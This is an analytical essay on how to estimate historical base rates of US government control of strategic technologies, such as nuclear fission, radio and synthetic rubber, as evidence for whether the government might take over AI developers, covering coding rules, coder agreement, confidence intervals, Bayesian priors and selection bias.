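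One reason not to count soft nationalization is that, if he is right, there is nothing left to forecast. Another is that the definition includes almost everything. All twelve technologies in the table had government contracts, public research money or rules of their own, so the base rate would be 100%, which doesn't help distinguish the integrated circuit from plutonium. When readers of the essay objected that contracts and some kinds of oversight fall short of nationalization, its authors agreed that the term doesn't suit many of the individual policies.

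The four questions can be used to count part of it, because most of the stronger policies change the answer to one of them. Board seats and approval of training runs affect who decides on development. A licence for AI developers affects who may produce, rules about customers affect who may use, and share purchases affect ownership. Reporting requirements, cybersecurity standards and special taxes don't change any of the answers, at least directly, so a researcher could leave these policies out. The Cairo Review describes a similar progression for AI, from reporting and testing, through official permission for certain releases, to classified work and government claims on computing power. Under this rule, the researcher would start counting at official permission.

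A researcher who wanted one number for soft nationalization could count how often the government shared or took over development decisions, because that is closest to what people seem to fear or hope for. The government did so for aircraft, synthetic rubber and communications satellites, which are three of the nine technologies at risk (33%).

That is still a much weaker event than the takeover in the question about OpenAI and Anthropic. Only synthetic rubber comes close to such a takeover, but even in that case the government left the rubber companies' shares with their owners and gave up the plants in the 1950s.

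## When should an outcome be read, and would two coders agree?

A coder recording the status of American synthetic rubber in 1943 would find state-owned plants, while one recording its status in 1960 would find private companies selling an ordinary product, and both would be right. A researcher therefore needs a rule for choosing the date at which each outcome is coded, and some evidence that a second coder following the same rules would record the same thing.

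### Nuclear technology at three dates

Nuclear technology was a state monopoly under the 1946 act. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. A commercial licence could last up to forty years and could not go to a company under foreign control. The Atomic Energy Commission could issue one only after finding that the type of reactor had practical value. Until then, companies could get licences for research and demonstration.

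But Congress kept the fuel under government ownership, including all plutonium and enriched uranium made by licensed companies. The government paid the company a fair price for making the material and charged the owners of commercial reactors for using it. Private atomic weapons remained illegal.

In 1964 Congress let companies own nuclear fuel too. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said that government ownership of all such fuel was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". *Public Law 88-489* (1964), also called the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), ended the government's exclusive ownership but kept government control of the material, "whether owned by the Government or others". Its last part preserves the Commission's power to regulate both fuel and reactors. This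 wasn't a release, because companies still needed permission to have the fuel.

| Part of the technology | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | State monopoly | State monopoly | State monopoly |
| Reactors | State monopoly | Regulated private firm | Regulated private firm |
| Fuel | State monopoly | None (state-owned, but companies could make and use it under licence) | Regulated private firm |

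In 1954 each of the three parts has a different code. A coder who enters "nuclear technology" as one case has to decide which part to code, and a rule about dates won't help.

The date of a law can also differ from the date of its effects. No private company owned a power reactor on the day Congress passed the 1954 act. The answer to who may produce the technology changes that day, but the answer to who owns it changes only when a company has built a reactor.

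The 1954 act also allowed the Commission to suspend licences, take back fuel and order the operation of private plants, with compensation, if Congress declared a war or national emergency. A coder should ignore this power unless the government used it, but a forecaster might care that private ownership came with this condition.

### Three reading rules

A researcher could record each technology's outcome when the first version worked, at a fixed interval after that, or when state control was greatest. The table applies these rules to five of the twelve technologies coded earlier, using a ten-year interval. "State" means the government owned the technology or made the development decisions alone.

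| Technology | First working version | Ten years later | Most state-controlled point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Private (1876) | Private (1886) | State (1918) |
| Radio | Private (1906) | Private, with licences (1916) | State (1918) |
| Aircraft manufacture | Private (1903) | Private (1913) | Shared (1943) |
| Nuclear fission | State (1942) | State (1952) | State (1946) |
| Electronic computer | State (1945) | Private (1955) | State (1945) |

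The rate of state control is 2/5 (40%) at the first working version, 1/5 (20%) ten years later and 4/5 (80%) at the most state-controlled point. These five technologies aren't representative, because they were included for having codes that mostly change. Still, all three columns cover the same history, and the highest rate is four times the lowest.

Reading the outcome at a technology's first working version suits the question of who will control the first AGI, but it is a poor way to study nationalization because it misses later takeovers, such as those of the telephone and radio. Three of the eleven participants in the workshop for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* thought the government was more likely to acquire an AI system once it existed and officials realized it was strategically important. Several also thought the government might care more about later systems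 than about the one in the forecast.

Reading outcomes after a fixed interval suits a question about a particular day, such as whether the US government will own OpenAI on 31 December 2035. But a single reading can easily miss a short takeover. The first radio broadcast was in 1906, and the Navy took over radio in 1917. A reading after ten years would miss the takeover, one after twelve years would show the Navy in control, and one after fifteen years would show the industry in private hands again.

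The starting point matters just as much. The table counts from the first reactor in 1942. A coder who counted from the atomic bomb in 1945 would read the outcome in 1955, when private companies could already own reactors.

Scoring each technology at its most state-controlled point suits the question of whether the government will ever take control. This rule tends to give older technologies higher scores, because governments have had longer to act and a later return to private ownership doesn't lower the score. The telephone, for example, scores as state-controlled because of a single year. If the time from 1876 to the end of 2019 is divided into sixteen nine-year periods, the government ran the network in only one of them.

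The question about OpenAI and Anthropic covers a takeover at any time from 2027 to 2035, and none of the three rules quite fits it. The best match is to read the outcome at the most state-controlled point within each nine-year period. The researcher should also set a minimum duration for a takeover, or decide that a seizure of about three weeks, like that of the railroads in the Second World War, counts as much as a permanent one.

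Recording the start and end year of every arrangement would be safer than choosing one date per technology. The entry for reactors would then read "state monopoly, 1946–1954; regulated private firm, from 1954". Anyone could apply whichever rule fits their forecast without researching the history again.

### Which stage was the invention?

The 2024 count doesn't use the same stage of a technology as "the invention" in every entry, as its author concedes. A scientific breakthrough often comes well before the first full deployment, which often comes before anyone solves the problems of using the technology on a large scale.

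One reader objected that the airplane scored 0 even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the US government during the Second World War. The author replied that the score came from Anderson-Samways, who had treated the Wright brothers as the relevant inventors. By that logic, the reader answered, AI won't be government-controlled either, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks with little government involvement. (The US Navy did pay for some of Rosenblatt's work, but paying for research is not the same as making half of the decisions.)

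The author answered that nobody knows which stage will matter for AGI. It could come from a breakthrough in basic science, from making systems much larger, or from combining existing technologies in a new way. A list that mixes stages therefore seemed reasonable.

This is only partly convincing. Averaging over the stages makes sense if we don't know which one matters, but the count uses only one stage for each technology, so the score depends on which stage someone happened to pick. It would be better to score every technology at each stage and weight the stages by how important they might be for AGI, as the author suggests. In the critic's view, the airplane would score 0 for 1903 and 1 for the Second World War. A forecaster who gave the later stage a weight of 70% would score the airplane 0.7. That change alone would raise the total from 7.7 to 8.4, and the base rate from 28% to 31%.

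The count defines control by who makes the decisions just before AGI first works, which also settles more of the dispute than the author's answer suggests. Whatever leads to AGI, the Wright brothers in 1903 are a fair comparison for that moment. Rosenblatt in the 1950s is not, because his neural network was only an early step toward AGI. If an entry refers to a breakthrough that came long before the technology worked, its date should change.

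Anderson-Samways and Delaney use a clearer rule in their forecast, counting a project from the start of the training run until the system reaches the required level of ability. If developers no longer train AI in separate runs by then, the project is the final concerted push that produces the system. The start of that push is harder to date for a technology like the computer, which several groups were building at once.

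The critic has a stronger case if the question is about nationalization. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell working AI systems, so they resemble the aircraft companies of the 1930s more than the Wright brothers.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Even with a fixed date, two careful people may code the same technology differently. Suppose they each code the same 20 technologies and agree on 14, or 70%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they would agree on some cases even if they assigned the labels at random.

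How often depends on how common each label is. Suppose that each coder uses "regulated private firm" for 8 technologies, "state monopoly" for 6, "release" for 4 and "chartered corporation" for 2. If both assigned their labels at random in these proportions, the chance that they would give a technology the same label is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

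kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These two coders achieved 57% of the agreement possible beyond chance. This counts as "moderate" under a common rule of thumb, although the cut-offs are arbitrary. With only 20 technologies, the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.86.

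Both coders found six state monopolies in 20 cases, so both would report a base rate of 30%, but they may not have chosen the same six technologies. In the worst case, all six of their disagreements involve the monopoly label. They would then agree on only three monopolies, and each would have three more that the other coded as something else. Depending on how those disagreements were resolved, the rate could be anywhere from 15% (3/20) to 45% (9/20).

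In the best case, the two coders disagree only about the other labels, and the 30% isn't in dispute. Kappa is 0.57 whether or not their disagreements affect the 30%, so a researcher should publish the base rate under each coder's codes and list the disputed cases.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare events such as takeovers. Suppose two coders each find one takeover among 20 technologies, but choose different technologies. They agree on 18 of 20 cases, or 90%, and both report a base rate of 5%. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is about −0.05.

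Neither study reports independent double coding. Almost all the codes in the 2024 count came from Anderson-Samways, and its author adjusted some of them. That review is useful, but someone who starts from another person's codes will probably agree with more of them than someone who codes the cases independently. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* mentions no second coder and gives no figure for agreement. Nor can the two studies serve as independent checks on each other, since Anderson-Samways worked on the cases for both.

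Anderson-Samways and Delaney checked whether their participants understood the categories in the forecast. Each participant's probabilities for the five forms of a government-led project should add up to their overall forecast. The sum matched exactly for seven of the eleven participants, was off by one percentage point for three, and was off by eight points for one. This suggests that most participants understood how the categories fit together, but it doesn't show that two people would put ARPANET in the same category.

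### Written rules, blind coding and published reasons

Written rules can remove many disagreements before coding starts, especially if they cover awkward cases. For example, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* classifies a company that willingly signs a government contract as a contractor, even if the government later forces it to put that contract first. If the government forces the company to accept the contract, the paper classifies the case as legal compulsion. It classifies Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as a government laboratory because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner runs it.

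Similar rules for historical cases would specify which part of the technology to code, which event starts the period, how long the period lasts, and whether a law counts from the day it passes or from its first use. Without such rules, one coder might describe reactors in 1946 and another reactors in 1964, and they would appear to disagree about state control when they had only picked different years.

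For double coding, two people should work from the same sources without seeing each other's answers. They can't be completely blind to the outcomes, because anyone will recognize the atomic bomb and know what happened to it. But the researcher can give them sources that stop at the end of the period being coded, so that they don't read about later events. It would also help if the coders hadn't chosen the technologies and didn't know which base rate the researcher expected.

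The coders should first practise on technologies that aren't on the list, and the researcher can rewrite any rule that confused them. If they practised on the real cases, discussed their differences and coded the same cases again, kappa would rise partly because they remembered the discussion. After the real coding, a third person can settle the disputes, but the published kappa should be calculated from the coders' original answers.

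With 35 technologies and the four questions about ownership, decisions, production and use, each coder gives 140 answers for each period, which is manageable. A separate kappa for each question would show which rules need more work. If the coders nearly always agreed about who owned a technology but often disagreed about who made the decisions, the base rate for ownership would be the safer one to use. A high kappa wouldn't prove that the codes are right, though, since two people can apply the same bad rule consistently.

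The researcher should also publish a short reason for each code, with the date and the source. Anderson-Samways explained why the airplane scored 0, so the critic and the 2024 count's author could see that they disagreed about whether to look at 1903 or the 1940s. With only the score, they might have argued about whether Boeing worked for the government, which neither of them doubted.

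## How much can a few dozen cases show?

Even if two coders agreed on every entry, the 2024 count would give only a rough estimate of how often governments control important technologies, because it has just 27.5 cases. A fair coin often comes up heads only three times in ten tosses. Similarly, the count could easily have come out at 28% if the true rate were 20% or 40%.

### Intervals for the published rates

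A confidence interval puts a range around such a rate. If researchers drew many samples from the same process and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the sample is the list of technologies, and the true rate is the chance that the US government controls a technology of that kind. Repeated sampling is a little strange to imagine for history, which happened only once, but the interval is a reasonable way to allow for luck in how each case turned out.

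The usual textbook method for calculating a 95% interval takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this method is unreliable, sometimes even in large samples. For example, when the true rate is 50% and there are 12 cases, the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time. If none of the cases had the outcome, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the outcome can never happen.

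For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which usually give similar answers. The Wilson interval contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. If X of n cases had the outcome, p is X/n and z is 1.96, then

midpoint = (X + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

half-width = z√n ÷ (n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)).

For the 2024 count, X is 7.7 and n is 27.5, so

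midpoint = (7.7 + 1.92) ÷ (27.5 + 3.84) = 0.307

half-width = 0.328 × √(0.202 + 0.035) = 0.159.

The interval is therefore about 15% to 47%. This is approximate because the formula assumes each case scores 0 or 1, and the 2024 count includes some fractional scores.

The next table does the same for the five classes in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, using the smallest counts that fit the published percentages.

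| Class | Smallest count | State-led share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| Ambitious STEM technologies | 5 of 8 | 63% | 31% to 86% |
| Dual-use technologies | 4 of 7 | 57% | 25% to 84% |
| Megaprojects | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% |
| Past AI developments | 3 of 13 | 23% | 8% to 50% |

Larger counts would narrow these intervals, but not by much. For instance, if the dual-use share were 8 of 14, the interval would be 33% to 79%.

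Every interval in the table includes the rates from 46% to 50%, so chance could explain much of the variation among the five classes, though their true rates may still differ. If all five had the same true rate, differences at least this large would occur about 12% of the time, according to a chi-squared test that treats the entries as independent.

The gap between megaprojects and past AI developments looks more solid, at 55 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 12 to 76 points. But five classes make ten pairs, and anyone who picks out the most different pair will tend to find a large gap. The filters that define these two classes probably widened this gap too.

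The takeover rates rebuilt from seven general-purpose technologies are just as uncertain. The US government took over the whole industry in one of the seven cases, or 14%, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 51%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are reliable only if the list is a fair sample, the coders scored each case correctly, and everyone defines control the same way. The earlier results show how much these conditions matter. The three classes that both studies used average 53% in the IAPS study, outside the 2024 count's interval of 15% to 47%. Removing foreign inventions changed the rate by more than the interval allows. The intervals are also calculated as if the cases were independent, and they should be wider if some technologies share a cause.

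### War, peace and cost

Splitting a small list leaves few cases in each group. In the 2024 count, for example, the US government controlled 5.37 of the 15.5 technologies from the two world wars and the Cold War (35%) and 2.33 of the 12 from peacetime (19%).

The difference is 15 percentage points before rounding the rates. Its standard error comes from adding the uncertainty of the two rates:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 15.5 + 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.166.

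Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives about 33 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −17 to +48 points. This is the textbook method again, but a method based on Wilson intervals gives a similar range of −18 to +43. Both ranges include zero and a difference of 40 points, so the data don't establish that the government controlled more technologies in wartime or that war made no difference.

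If the true rates were 35% and 19%, a researcher would need about 260 technologies, 130 from each kind of period, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There have probably not been that many technologies comparable to advanced AI.

There are still good reasons to expect a wartime effect. Governments spend more on weapons during wars, and according to the 2024 count, many of the wartime innovations had an explicit connection to a war. That argument relies on the histories of particular technologies, and it would be about as convincing if the two rates had been equal. In that count, the split also mostly separates 1914 through the end of the Cold War from all other years. Anything else that distinguished that period, such as the growth of the federal government, could have produced the same difference.

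The author then used the two rates to build two scenarios for AGI. In the peaceful scenario, the next ten years are peaceful, as are 80% of the years after that. In the cold war scenario, the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and 70% of later years are peaceful. The author used a Metaculus forecast to put 56% of the weight on the next ten years, and got a 20% chance of government control in the peaceful scenario and 30% in the cold war scenario. This 10-point gap is about 60% of the difference between the wartime and peacetime rates, so it has the same problem, with an interval from about −10 to +29 points.

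The split by cost rests on even less data. A technology counted as costly if its final developer spent a share of GDP that would be worth more than a billion dollars today. The government controlled 3 of the 8 costly technologies (38%) and 4.7 of the other 19.5 (24%). The 95% interval for the difference is about −25 to +52 percentage points. If one of the three costly projects the government controlled had been private, the rate for costly technologies would have been 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper ones.

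The rate for costly technologies also depends on where the cost threshold is set. ARPANET cost about $675 million in today's dollars and was the only case in the high hundreds of millions. A slightly lower threshold would move it into the costly group, whose rate would then be 4/9 (44%) if the government controlled ARPANET and 3/9 (33%) if it didn't.

Because frontier AI is expensive, the author suggests giving each costly case three times the weight of a cheaper one:

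(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 = 31%.

Counting a case three times adds no new information, so the denominator of 43.5 doesn't represent a larger sample. Weighting makes the estimate more relevant to AI but less certain, because the weighted rate is only about as precise as an unweighted rate from 21 cases.

The author also looked for a decline in government control since the 1880s by sorting the technologies into chronological groups of three. Apart from a peak around 1945, no trend was obvious. But if the government controlled one technology in a group of three, the 95% interval for the rate of control is 6% to 79%. With intervals that wide, a large decline could easily go unnoticed, and the author accepts that there may have been one.

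### When no takeovers appear in the data

One workshop participant doubted that the government would nationalize an AI company because none of the 35 cases involved nationalization. But a rate of 0/35 doesn't justify forecasting a 0% chance.

Medical researchers often face this problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a serious side effect. They use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event didn't happen in any of n cases, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its true rate is about 3/n.

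The rule comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 35 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/35, or 8.6%, and the exact formula gives 8.2%. But the right denominator is the number of cases at risk, which was probably between 14 and 21. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three only for samples above 30, so the exact formula is better here. It gives an upper limit of 13% for 21 cases and 19% for 14.

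The 95% level is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favors a formula that lets researchers choose another level, partly because pilot studies are small and exploratory. With 14 cases at risk, an 80% limit would be 11%.

An upper limit is not a best guess, though. To get one, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (what they believed before seeing the data) with the cases. A convenient kind of prior works like a set of imaginary cases. If the prior is worth *a* imaginary takeovers and *b* imaginary non-takeovers, then after k real takeovers in n cases

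estimated rate = (k + a) ÷ (n + a + b).

Laplace's rule sets both *a* and *b* to 1, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand. The Jeffreys prior sets both to one half, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. The same calculation gives a credible interval, which contains the true rate with a stated probability if the prior is right.

The table gives the results for zero takeovers. For the last two columns, the forecaster would be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than the number in brackets.

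| Cases | Rule of three | Exact 95% limit | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (all cases) | 8.6% | 8.2% | 2.7% (8.0%) | 1.4% (5.3%) |
| 21 (at risk, high estimate) | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.3% (12.7%) | 2.3% (8.6%) |
| 14 (at risk, low estimate) | 21.4% | 19.3% | 6.3% (18.1%) | 3.3% (12.6%) |

Laplace's rule gives about twice the rate of the Jeffreys prior in every row. More cases would lower both estimates, but Laplace's would stay about double the other as long as there were no takeovers. Both priors are supposed to represent having no particular opinion. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that Laplace's prior agrees with the rule of three, while most other common priors of this kind, including the Jeffreys prior, do not.

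Brown and colleagues also found that the upper end of the Jeffreys interval is too low when there are no events. For 14 cases, it is 16% in their table and 23% in their corrected version. The 16% is higher than the 12.6% above because their interval leaves 2.5% of the probability above its upper end instead of 5%.

Priors based on actual knowledge can differ much more. Suppose a lawyer thinks that modern courts make takeovers rare and starts from a rate of 2%, giving it the weight of 50 cases. A historian who has read about wartime seizures starts from 25%, with the weight of 20 cases. Both then learn that there were no takeovers among 14 technologies. The lawyer's estimate falls to 1/64, or 1.6%, and the historian's falls to 5/34, or 15%, so the historian still thinks a takeover is about nine times as likely.

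Even so, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends informative priors when there are no events. The supposedly neutral priors conflict, so a forecaster can't avoid the choice by picking one of them. It is better to state what you believe and why, so that readers can substitute their own numbers. A reader could then ask whether the Supreme Court's decision on the steel mills justifies giving the lawyer's belief the weight of 50 cases.

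The same paper warns against using the 95% upper limit as the forecast out of caution. Suppose a foundation divides its money between preparing for nationalized AI and preparing for private AI in proportion to their probabilities. If it used 19% instead of 6% for nationalization, it would spend about three times as much on nationalized AI, which would leave less money to prepare for private AI, the more likely outcome.

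None of these formulas helps if the researchers would have missed a takeover. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the doctors looked for them, and for how long. The IAPS study's rules left almost no way for a takeover to count, so finding none in its 35 cases is much weaker evidence than finding none in a search designed to find them.

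### The regression behind the 59% estimate

Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave the workshop's participants an interactive tool that combined the five classes into one estimate. It uses a linear regression, which estimates how much each feature of a technology raises or lowers the chance that the government led its development. A simple model of this type is

chance = b₀ + b₁ × general-purpose + b₂ × ambitious + b₃ × dual-use + b₄ × megaproject + b₅ × past AI.

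Each feature is 1 if the technology belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. The computer finds the values of b₀ to b₅ that best fit the 35 innovations and uses them to predict the chance for a new technology. The tool uses flat priors, which favor no effect size over another before the data are included.

Users weight each class by how relevant they think it is to AI. If all the weights are 1, the tool gives a 59% chance that a government-led project builds and acquires the AI system in question, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. A 90% Wilson interval around 59% based on only three cases would be about as wide.

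The interval is wide partly because each innovation provides so little information. Each was either state-led or not, and the model has to estimate five or six numbers from 35 such outcomes.

It is also hard to separate the effects of the features with this model. At most seven of the 35 innovations belong to more than one class, if the minimum counts are right. We can't learn from an innovation that belongs only to the dual-use class what happens when a dual-use technology is also a megaproject. That evidence has to come from the few innovations with several features, and they are hard to interpret. For example, the Manhattan Project was ambitious, expensive and dual-use, so we can't tell from it which of these features led the government to run it.

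The prediction for AI is harder still, because AI arguably has all five features. With the minimum counts, at most one innovation could belong to all five classes, and probably none does. The model must therefore add up effects that have rarely or never been observed together, and their errors add up too. Adding them also assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are, which may be wrong, since governments might care about high costs only when a technology has military uses. A linear model can also predict a probability above 100%.

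Averaging the five class rates avoids most of these problems. The average is 52%, with a 90% interval of roughly 40% to 65% if the classes don't overlap. This interval is much narrower than the tool's, but it covers only the average rate across five kinds of technology, which is easier to estimate than the rate for a technology that belongs to all five. The wider interval probably better reflects the uncertainty about AI.

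The participants may have seen it that way too. They could give intervals for their forecasts, and these averaged 49 percentage points wide at the start of the workshop and 50 at the end. Seeing the historical data and discussing the question made them no more certain on average.

### Narrow classes, broad classes and partial pooling

A researcher who wants a better estimate can look for closer matches to AI or for more cases, but usually can't find both. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice doesn't settle how many cases are enough, but a rough calculation can help.

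Suppose that the government takes over 30% of technologies that closely resemble AI and 45% of strategic technologies in general. A researcher can estimate the rate for AI from a narrow class of 5 close matches or a broad class of 35 looser ones. The narrow class gives the right rate on average, but with 5 cases the typical error is 20 percentage points. The broad class overestimates the rate by 15 points on average and has a random error of 8 points. This bias and random error combine to give a typical error of 17 points (√(15² + 8²)), so the broad class does slightly better. With 8 or more close matches, the narrow class would be better.

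In practice nobody knows that the broad class is off by 15 points, because finding out would take a good estimate for the narrow class. Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves the rate in each small class toward the overall rate, and moves it further when the class has fewer cases. In its simplest form,

pooled rate = (k + m × overall rate) ÷ (n + m),

where k of the n cases in the class had the outcome and the overall rate counts as m extra cases. This is the same formula as for the imaginary takeovers, except that the prior now comes from the other classes.

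A hierarchical model estimates m from the data. The more the classes differ beyond what chance would explain, the smaller m is and the less the model pulls each class's rate toward the overall rate. For the IAPS classes, the minimum counts give an overall rate of 21/42, or 50%, and a rough calculation from the spread of the five rates suggests m is about 8.

| Class | Own rate | Pooled rate (m = 8) |
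|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | 46% |
| Ambitious STEM technologies | 63% | 56% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | 53% |
| Megaprojects | 78% | 65% |
| Past AI developments | 23% | 33% |

The range narrows from 23–78% to 33–65%. Someone who thinks AI will follow the pattern of past AI developments would start from 33% instead of 23%, because 13 cases aren't enough to justify ignoring the other classes.

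But five classes are too few to estimate m well. Chance could plausibly explain all the differences between them, in which case every class should have the same rate of 50%. A researcher should therefore show results for several values of m. For example, if m were 2, past AI developments would have a pooled rate of 27%.

Partial pooling also assumes that nobody had a reason to expect a higher rate in one class than in another. Anderson-Samways and Delaney had such reasons, particularly for megaprojects, so moving that class's estimated rate toward the average could remove a real difference. A better model would predict each class's rate from its cost or expected profits and move the estimate toward that prediction, but five classes provide very little data for this. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a hierarchical model only to combine the participants' forecasts, not the historical classes.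 Their flat prior pulled those results toward 50% because there were only eleven participants.

The method could be more useful for takeovers, where close matches to AI are especially scarce. Suppose a researcher finds four cases like radio in 1917, in which private companies were developing a young technology with obvious military uses, and the government took over the technology in two of them. The narrow rate is 50%. If the rate for a broader class is 14% and m is 8, the pooled rate is (2 + 8 × 0.14) ÷ (4 + 8), or 26%. If the government had taken over three of the four instead, the pooled rate would rise only to 34%, while the narrow rate would rise to 75%.

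## Do well-known cases overstate state control?

Confidence intervals and pooled rates are useful only if the list of technologies is reasonably representative. People listing strategic technologies will probably remember the atomic bomb and the Apollo program before synthetic rubber or the integrated circuit. The bomb and Apollo are famous partly because the US government ran them on an enormous scale, so a list that starts from memory may contain too many state-run projects.

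### Choosing cases by their outcome

Social scientists call the general problem selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because of their outcomes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how it misled researchers trying to explain economic growth. They often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast. All five governments tightly controlled workers while their economies grew fastest, so many researchers concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow.

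To find out whether slow-growing countries repressed labor just as much, Geddes scored labor repression in a much larger group of developing countries. A country got 1 if its unions were free and strikes were fairly common, and 4 if the government banned or completely controlled unions, strikes never happened, or violence against workers was severe. She compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth and, if anything, countries that repressed labor more grew slightly more slowly.

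Her result for East Asia, where repression accounted for 56% of the variation, is more relevant to lists of technologies. Specialists on East Asia studied these countries because they knew them, not because of their growth rates. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region still largely meant selecting for high growth.

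The IAPS study covers megaprojects, and choosing projects for their high cost tends to select government projects too. Its 78% rate may be a fair estimate for other megaprojects, possibly including AI, but it would be a mistake to use it for strategic technologies in general.

Politicians also tend to reason from a few famous cases. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that leaders use historical analogies to make decisions as well as to justify them. Khong used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to trace America's choices in Vietnam to analogies with the Korean War, the Munich agreement with Hitler, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu.

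In *Afghanistanization*, Hornstein (2021) draws on Khong's work to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. People tend to pick analogies that come to mind easily (the availability heuristic) or that look similar on the surface (the representativeness heuristic). Hornstein thinks both probably contributed to the comparison.

The effect may be weaker for a researcher compiling a list of technologies than for a president deciding whether to go to war, because the researcher has more time. But the extra time doesn't help much if the researcher spends it thinking of other famous examples.

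Khong's argument also gives forecasters a reason to pay attention to famous cases, because officials who reason from the Manhattan Project may be more likely to start a similar project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A forecaster could reasonably raise the odds of a government project because of this, but should make that adjustment separately from the base rate, which should measure how often governments took control, regardless of which cases officials remember.

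### How much salience changes the rate

A researcher's list of strategic technologies will tend to overstate state control if state-run technologies are more salient, meaning they come to mind more easily. Suppose the state ran 20 of 60 strategic technologies, or 33%, and the researcher lists each state-run technology with a probability of 0.8 and each private one with a probability of 0.4. On average, the list will contain 16 state-run technologies and 16 private ones, a rate of 50%, even if the researcher codes every entry correctly.

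In general, let p be the true rate, s the chance of listing a state-run technology, and q the chance of listing a private one. Then

listed rate = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × q).

Only the ratio of s to q matters. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would produce a much shorter list but about the same expected rate. The arithmetic is the same as for a circular definition of "strategic", but here the bias comes from memory. The table shows the listed rate for several ratios.

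| True rate | s/q = 0.5 | s/q = 1 | s/q = 2 | s/q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 33% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

More cases don't solve the problem. If the researcher collected 320 technologies in the same way and half were state-run, the 95% interval would be narrow, about 45% to 55%, but it wouldn't include the true rate of 33%.

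The formula also works in reverse. If r is the listed rate, then

true rate = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × s/q).

The 2024 count's rate of 28% implies a true rate of 16% if state-controlled technologies are twice as likely to be remembered as others, and 44% if they are half as likely. Uncertainty about which cases are remembered can therefore matter as much as the small number of cases, which alone gave an interval of 15% to 47%.

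This bias doesn't affect some comparisons. In the 2024 count, the odds of government control were about 1.9 times as high for costly technologies (3 to 5, or 0.60) as for cheaper ones (4.7 to 14.8, or 0.32). If s/q is the same in both groups, salience multiplies both odds by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. But a costly government project like Apollo is probably much easier to remember than a cheap one, which would make the 1.9 too high.

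### Which precedents recent writers use

Recent writers on government control of AI rely on quite different precedents. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes the state's small role in AI as a departure from earlier strategic technologies. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that governments and strategic technologies follow different paths to "the same destination". Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table compares their precedents with other technologies they could have used.

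| Text | Precedents | Some of those left out |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Nuclear weapons, space exploration, telecommunications | Computers, aircraft manufacture, electricity, the internet |
| Grogan | Nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications, cryptography | Computers, aircraft manufacture, electricity, recombinant DNA |
| Thierer | Airlines, telecommunications and broadcasting, the internet, U.S. Steel, Intel | Nuclear technology, space launch, GPS, aircraft manufacture |

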